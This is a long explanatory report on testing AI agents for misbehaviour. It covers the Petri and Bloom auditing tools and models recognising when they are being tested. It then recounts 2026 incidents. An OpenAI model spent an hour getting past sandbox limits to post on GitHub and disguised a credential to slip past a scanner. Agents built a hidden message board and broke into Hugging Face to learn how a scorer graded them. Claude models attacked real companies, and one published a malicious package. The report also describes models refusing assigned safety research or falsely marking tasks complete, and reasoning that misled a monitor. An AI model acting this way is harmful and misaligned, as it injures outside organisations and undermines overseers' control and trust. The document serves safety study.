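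### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri is for finding behaviours that researchers may not expect. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced a companion tool, *Bloom*, to measure how often a known behaviour appears. A researcher describes the behaviour, and language models then work out what would count as an instance, write many scenarios that might bring it out, play the users and tools, and score the transcripts. Bloom doesn't roll conversations back, so each run counts once.

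Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including self-preservation and sabotage that the model was told to carry out over a long task. They generated three sets of 100 runs for each behaviour in each model and calculated the share of runs that scored at least 7 out of 10.

To check whether Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed ten models to behave in odd ways, then compared them with ordinary copies. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the odd behavior was self-promotion, and the ordinary model showed it just as much. On 40 transcripts, scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated strongly with people's scores (0.86). The team had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes, which probably raised the correlation.

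The percentages still depend on the tester. One of the odd models had instructions to become steadily more peppy during a conversation. The judge's scores for this model and the ordinary one differed by about 6 points when other models played the user, but by only about 1 point when GPT-5 did. Bloom's simulated user also tries to bring out the behaviour, so a rate of 10% applies to conversations with that kind of pressure.

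In repeated runs, some scenarios brought out a behaviour nearly every time, some almost never did, and the rest varied from run to run. Running more scenarios is therefore often more informative than repeating the same few.

### When the target recognizes the test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, but a model that recognizes the test may behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it creates a distribution shift that more runs can't fix. As with the coin that always lay at the end of the level, a policy of always behaving well can produce the same test results as a policy of behaving well only when a situation looks like a test.

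The first version of Petri gave target models many clues that they were being tested. In one scenario, the messages were dated 2024, so a model trained on more recent text could tell that the conversation wasn't live. Anthropic also compared the messages that auditors wrote as users with a large collection of real user messages. The auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

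Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two sources of evaluation awareness. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible user or a fake-looking tool output. Task-driven awareness comes from the task itself, such as an unusually sensitive assignment. Better simulation can remove only the environment-driven kind. Task-driven awareness may do less harm to a test's validity, because a real assignment of the same kind would raise the same suspicion.

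### A simulated coding assistant at an AI company

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. They built on Petri to simulate a version of Claude Code working inside Anthropic. To make the simulation convincing, they inspected the requests the real Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, then copied its tools and the way it manages its context.

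The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the target worked alone, and whether the work would change the target itself or another model. For example, the target might have to produce training data that makes its own model less inclined to preserve itself, and could sabotage the work by quietly producing poor data.

They first tested how realistic the simulation was. They summarized tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, ran the same tasks in the simulation, and showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated. Most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the new simulation as less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons.

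Models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use. They often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive, so most of their remaining awareness of being tested seemed to come from the tasks themselves.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. An automatic grader flagged a small number of runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. In most of these, the tested model had taken a poor approach and openly explained why.

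However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Claude Opus 4.5 preview often refused to do the research. In some refusals, the model defended a model's self-preservation as valid. In others, it said that it shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval. When working alone, both models often used a tool to mark the task as complete without attempting it. They sometimes did the work after two or three automatic reminders.

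Refusals also occurred outside the tests, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to help one of the institute's researchers format descriptions of these scenarios. An open refusal is much safer than sabotage because people can see it, but they can't learn from it how honestly the model would have done the work.

The Claude Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this possibility, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning.

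These rates depend on how one counts branches. Suppose an auditor keeps rolling back until the target stops refusing, which produces four branches, and the target mentions a test only in the first. The rate is then 0% for the last branch, 25% on average and 100% for "any branch". Souly and colleagues therefore reported all three. Counting only the last branch makes a model look less aware of being tested, because auditors tend to abandon branches in which the target voices suspicion.

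The absence of sabotage in the scenarios is limited evidence that a model won't sabotage research. It might do so only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, or in a kind of research the scenarios didn't cover.

### Making the simulation more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, addressed environment-driven awareness in two ways. A realism classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and triggers a rewrite if the action seems implausible. The researchers also revised the seeds by adding specific names and places, removing statements that nobody was watching, and moving the opportunities for misbehaviour to later, less conspicuous points.

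On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned being tested in 30% of transcripts would do so in about 16% with both changes.

After the researchers revised the scenarios to make models less likely to say they were being tested, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most models. This doesn't establish that awareness of the test had done little to improve their behaviour, because the researchers had no concrete evidence of how much unstated awareness fell. A model may have stopped mentioning the test while still recognizing it.

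Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that this was because the opportunities to misbehave were now so well hidden among ordinary material that some targets missed or ignored them. Making a test more realistic can therefore make it less informative, so an auditor needs to check that the target noticed the opportunity before counting its restraint as good behaviour.

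Petri 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new seeds covered situations such as several agents colluding or an agent finding private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. In the updated results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked.

Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said the move would help others see the results as neutral, a reasonable concern because its own model had received the best overall score in the pilot. The new version incorporates Bloom and lets users change the auditor and the target separately.

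Its most important addition is Dish, which runs the target inside a real coding scaffold (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI). Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the target gets the scaffold's own standing instructions and tool definitions, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. The same model can behave differently in different scaffolds, so using a real one also makes the test more relevant to the product people use.

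Most tool results are still simulated. When the target tries to open a file or run a command, Dish intercepts the call and the auditor writes the output. The first Petri report warned that auditors might struggle to imitate complex software or large calculations, and Dish doesn't remove that problem. A target that works on a large program for hours has many chances to notice that two invented files contradict each other.

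### How aware are the newest models?

The problem drew attention in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13% of automated audits, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

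Models' awareness of being tested has since increased. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness and did not always state it. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. They voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

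Anthropic now looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its words. An investigator model with interpretability tools examines each audit, and a judge scores whether the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that both happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, which counted only what that model said or did openly.

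cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This matters a great deal for interpreting a clean audit. If awareness influenced 43% of 555 runs and the model never misbehaves when it is aware, only about 316 runs are informative, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour rises from about 0.5% to 0.9%. That would be a modest correction. But if the model recognizes exactly those scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, even a very large number of clean runs would reveal nothing about what it does when it believes the situation is real.

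The same doubt applies to other test results. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Greater awareness might explain some of that fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 and used outside files or credentials in only 3.3% of scenarios. The awareness scores come from different scenarios, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

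Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company has started basing some scenarios on transcripts of real internal work, so that the tests look more like what its agents do every day.

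## What a long-running OpenAI model did that shorter tests had missed (2026)

Simulated audits are short compared with the work that companies now give their agents, and in 2026 OpenAI found that shorter tests had missed some of what a long-running model did. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, describes this internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

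OpenAI at first allowed only limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. During this use, the model took unwanted actions that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on what it had seen, and restored limited access several weeks before it published its account.

### An hour of persistence

In one failure, the model published a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a significant improvement. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It took about an hour to get past the technical restrictions that should have kept it off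 outside sites.

Earlier models had also set out to follow the wrong instruction, but they gave up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox blocked it. Their results looked safe because the models lacked persistence. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi argues that something has already gone badly wrong when a model knowingly looks for a way out of its sandbox, whether or not it finds one.

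OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. Leaking a training trick is harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken back a customer's private file either.

### When every step looks acceptable

Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In another case that OpenAI describes, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it did this to get past the scanner.

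A sequence of actions can also go wrong without any attempt to evade a control. Suppose a company lets its office agent look up the average salary of any group of five or more people, but never one person's salary. A manager asks how Mia's pay compares with that of the rest of her eight-person team.

1. The agent looks up the average for the whole team, which is $50,000. The group has eight people, so this is allowed.
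2. It looks up the average for the team without Mia, which is $48,000. The group has seven people, so this is allowed too.
3. It works out Mia's salary: $8 \times 50{,}000 - 7 \times 48{,}000 = 64{,}000$.
4. It tells the manager that Mia earns a third more than her colleagues do on average.

Neither lookup breaks the rule, the arithmetic needs no tool, and the final message contains no salary. A control that checks each action separately would therefore block nothing, even though the manager can now work out what Mia earns. Someone who read both lookups together could see the problem. The simulated user in BLINDSPOT exploits the same weakness on purpose.

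### Why the length of a test matters

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorized in each hour of work. The chance that it does so at least once in a 48-hour run is about 4.7%. If the risk is the same in every hour, developers can make up for short tests by running more of them, since 48 one-hour runs cover as much working time as one 48-hour run.

Running more short tests doesn't help if the risk depends on what happened earlier in the run. The NanoGPT model needed an hour to get past its restrictions, so a hundred half-hour tests might have recorded only failed attempts. Testers would have noticed those attempts if they read the transcripts, but not if they only checked whether anything had left the sandbox. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Short tests can't reveal that, just as 25-step games couldn't show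 what the shield-collecting agent would do once the monsters were gone.

A useful test has to resemble real work in content as well as length. An agent could work on a mathematics problem for a week without ever receiving two conflicting instructions about where to publish the answer. Realistic tests are hard to set up before anyone has used the model for real work.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user then examines what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions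 and see what the monitor had done.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to enter. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The outcome was mild partly by luck, because the command timed out.

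The replay provides little evidence of how the safeguards would handle problems OpenAI hadn't already seen, because the company chose situations in which something had gone wrong and had designed the safeguards with such failures in mind. It acknowledges that its reconstructions were imperfect and that the model might not repeat the same action, so an uneventful replay doesn't necessarily mean a safeguard worked. The account also gives no figures for how many actions the safeguards caught or how often they interrupted harmless work. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but this covered only several weeks of limited use.

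thezvi gives OpenAI credit for pausing the model and publishing the details, but doubts that monitoring can be a lasting solution for a model that will break restrictions to finish its task. Training the model to remember instructions does address one possible cause. It would have helped in the NanoGPT case if the model had forgotten the instruction to use Slack, but not if it had remembered the instruction and given the contest's rules priority.

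### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day this account appeared, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual product safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

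OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. It doesn't say whether this was the model that had entered the NanoGPT contest. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, played a smaller part.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). One agent that was stuck on its task realized it could leave messages for others in an internal service they all used to install software.

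About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them access to parts of its production systems and some private data.

Their apparent motive was to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Many hoped to learn how the scorer worked from information on Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' runs.

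OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Their technical skills were intact, but they misjudged how the test worked and tried to get a passing score instead of doing the task OpenAI had set.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

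### Tasks with no solution

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

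Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. An agent with a small budget fails an impossible task and stops, while one that can continue for days may run out of legitimate approaches and still have time to try illegitimate ones. Lv and colleagues saw a milder version of this when agents trained only on solvable problems made up answers to impossible ones.

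OpenAI's training had made the behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward for it. OpenAI now also rewards models for recognizing that a task is broken and either asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Distribution shift is part of the explanation. According to OpenAI, its models normally learn to collaborate through an official tool, so a message board shared by agents with unrelated tasks put them outside their usual training conditions. But agents had also, though rarely, used improvised channels during training, and training had reinforced this. The message board was therefore more familiar to the main model than OpenAI had intended.

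### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until July 19, but the investigation covered neither. It also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes only from OpenAI.

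The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended access even for its own researchers. So they couldn't test whether the model's agents would have behaved differently if the tasks had been solvable or if there had been no message board. OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

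GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

The evidence for the scale of the incident is stronger than the evidence for the motives. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

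### What many communicating agents add

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of discovering a harmful shortcut, so there is a 63% chance that at least one discovers it. If the agents are isolated, one uses it on average. If they share everything they find, a single discovery lets all 1,000 use it, and the average number of users rises to about 632, although no agent has become better at finding shortcuts.

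Something similar happened on the message board. After one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The 700 participants' decisions to attack therefore can't be treated as independent, and their number is a poor guide to how often an agent working alone would attack.

Communication also let work continue after individual runs ended. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then coordinated work by hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the group. A limit on how long each agent can run is much less effective if another agent can continue from its notes.

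Agents also influenced each other's judgment. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. But coordination was far from perfect, and agents sometimes ignored requests to pause or interfered with each other's work.

Reviewing each agent's whole trajectory would not catch everything such a group does. In the salary example, one agent could look up the team's average and post it on a shared board, and another could look up the average without Mia and do the subtraction. Neither agent's record would contain both lookups. A monitor would have to connect the two runs, which is much harder when thousands are under way and nobody expects the agents to communicate.

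OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the models in the ChatGPT scaffold, with its standing instructions, could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

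An alert also has to lead to action. In late May, an internal team had noticed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop it.

In September, OpenAI paused training after another model reached the internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

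## Agents trained in simulations act on the real internet (2026)

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the real internet during a security exercise and gained access to an outside organization's systems.

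Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious.

### Four exercises that were not offline

In each exercise, the model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products. The seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

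- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software kept it from quitting, and seven later attempts also failed. It then got into an outside organization's machine and read one person's private information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs, which gave it access to several hundred rows of customer data. In one run it deleted a user's account.
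- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched for the target on the internet and broke into an unrelated company's system, then recognized the company as real and stopped.

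By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In at least three of the incidents, the model turned to outside systems only after it had lost its target or had tried for a long time to get the flag and failed. The OpenAI agents did much the same on tasks they couldn't solve.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had reason to think that nothing they encountered was real, since Anthropic had told them they were offline and security exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three then under review, had stopped on its own. According to a critic's list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic gave Congress a similar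 explanation in a letter that it later walked back.

By August 31, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, examines those faults in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

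Most of the July explanation was based on what the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have relied on that reasoning to make such strong claims about what the models believed. In the following weeks, its researchers questioned the models at many points in the recorded runs, examined their internal activity, and reran them from edited versions of the transcripts. They still found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened.

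The two explanations are compatible. If the network had been sealed, none of this would have harmed anybody. But the open network doesn't explain why a model continued for hours after seeing strong evidence that it was online.

### How resampling works

Resampling tests whether a particular part of an agent's history caused what it did next. Suppose an agent has deleted a folder labelled "old", and its developers want to know whether the label mattered:

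1. They go back to the point in the transcript just before the deletion.
2. They run the model from there 100 times without changing anything. It deletes the folder in 60 of the runs.
3. They change the label to "in use" and run the model another 100 times.
4. They compare the two rates. If the model now deletes the folder in 5 runs, the label mattered a great deal. If it still does so in 58, the label made little difference, whatever the model wrote about it.

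If $h_t$ is the recorded history, $h'_t$ the edited one and $a$ the action in question, the experiment estimates

$$P_\pi(a \mid h'_t) - P_\pi(a \mid h_t).$$

This doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasons. The unedited reruns also show whether the original action was typical or a fluke.

Anthropic lists several weaknesses. When a rerun goes beyond one step, another Claude model makes up the tool outputs, as in Petri. Every rerun also inherits the earlier steps, so a model may misbehave partly because its history already shows it misbehaving. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

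### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic the most. Early in its run, the model noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It later explained away signs that it wasn't. For example, when security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

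To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly identified only three outputs, or about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't say either way for 27%.

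The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original run, because the copies had to answer a direct question and hadn't read the prompt that described the exercise as offline. Still, even in the passages of the original run where the model took a position, it called the evidence real only about 1.5% of the time. The model could recognize the evidence, but something in the original run's context kept it from doing so.

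Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880. It was close to zero after the scaffold first compacted the context, and still close to zero when the model published the package. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40%. Evidence that the system was real had accumulated throughout, so these swings suggest that the model's stated view depended heavily on how its context presented earlier events.

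Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission and insisted that nothing was real in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

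Anthropic used resampling experiments to test whether signs that the systems were real or fake changed the model's actions. It reran the model from two points, one where the model was still looking around and one where it was about to commit to its plan, and added details that made the systems look more real or more fake. At the second point, evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

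If Mythos 5 had been acting only because it thought nobody could get hurt, doubt about whether it was in a simulation should have made it more careful. To test whether certainty would change the model's behavior, Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was a live host on the public internet. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So Mythos 5 responded to certainty, but a strong possibility of harming strangers wasn't enough to stop it.

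Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Of 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 came with an internal signal that the environment was real. The tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers the 44 cases only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

The written reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic tried its software for reviewing completed transcripts on the Mythos 5 run. The software flagged about 1% of the actions when it was given the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the messages, tool calls and results. Reading an agent's reasoning normally helps a monitor catch harmful plans, but this monitor accepted the agent's premise that nothing was real.

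### A reminder that faded within three turns

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 was continuing mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers went to points just before harmful actions and inserted a message telling the model to deal only with systems explicitly named in its task. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between the message and the action:

| Turns between reminder and action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
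|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The message was still in the model's context after three turns, unlike a rule that has been left out of a summary. Anthropic calls this pattern a momentum effect and found it in the research model and Opus 4.7. Sinha and colleagues measured a similar effect, self-conditioning, in which wrong answers in a model's history made further wrong answers more likely.

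The drop may have other causes too. Models learn in training to respond to the latest message, and a reminder is no longer the latest message once the model takes another turn. When the reminder is three turns back, the history also shows the model ignoring it, which could suggest that the instruction didn't apply.

Any of these explanations suggests that a model might stop following a rule stated only once, at the start of a 34-hour run. The experiment covered only short gaps, and the reminder came after the model had already gone astray, so it doesn't show how well a model would keep to a rule it had followed from the beginning. A scaffold could repeat the rule at every step, but Anthropic doesn't report testing that.

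In August, Anthropic asked outside testers to state explicitly what is in scope, and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence that it is on the real internet.

### Different mistakes by two other models

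The research model tested much more seriously whether its internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens on the question, but wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic repeated this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

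Resampling also weakened the case for July's optimism about this model's decision to stop. When rerun from the point where it had recognized a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, a model that fails to stop early might never stop.

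Evidence about whether the company was real still affected this model's behavior more than Mythos 5's. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

When asked whether its target was a real operating company, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time, but it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission. Its reasoning was that the company must be part of the exercise because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission, the model answered every time that nobody had.

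In the unedited reruns, the agent kept engaging with the company's systems 69% of the time. With an added record showing a business several years old, the rate was 67%. It fell to 23% with a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. It fell to zero when a message from the operator prohibited access.

The three models kept their technical skills but made errors of judgment. Mythos 5 and the research model misjudged whether the systems were real. Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was allowed to do, so a warning that the systems were real would not have prevented its error. It is harder to say whether the models' shared drive to finish the task also counts as goal misgeneralization, because Anthropic had asked them to finish it.

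### Running the exercise again in a simulation

A handful of transcripts can't show how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic first had newer models continue the old transcripts. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every rerun and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. The newer models were also continuing another model's run, and only for a single turn.

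The researchers therefore built complete exercises with their internal version of Petri. In one, the model has to capture a flag, but the only solution lies outside the stated scope, on a realistic simulated internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, the rate of severely harmful runs was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

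Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly better than Mythos 5 on this test, but some other Claude models had lower rates of severe harm. Opus 4.6 did severe harm in 21% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 22% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. With 150 runs, the margin of error on a rate of 31% is about 7 percentage points even if the runs are independent, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are indistinguishable from each other and may not be much worse than the older models.

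The main objection to these figures is that nobody was hurt and a model that calls the exercise fake is right. In 76% of the harmful runs by Mythos 5, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they described the environment as a simulation.

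Mythos 5 had said the same thing on the real internet, so for that model the remark is little comfort. For the newer ones, the important question is how often they would make the same mistake. If a model does severe harm only when it calls its surroundings fake, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{calls it fake}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{calls it fake}).$$

A simulated exercise can't be used to measure how often a model would mistake the real internet for a simulation, so the rate of severe harm on the real internet could be much lower or higher than in the exercise. Suppose a model calls the exercise fake in 66% of runs and does severe harm in half of those, for an overall rate of 33%. If it called the real internet fake 5% of the time and still did severe harm in half of those cases, the rate there would be 2.5%. If it did so 90% of the time, the rate would be 45%. Anthropic did find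 that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and behaved better when they did.

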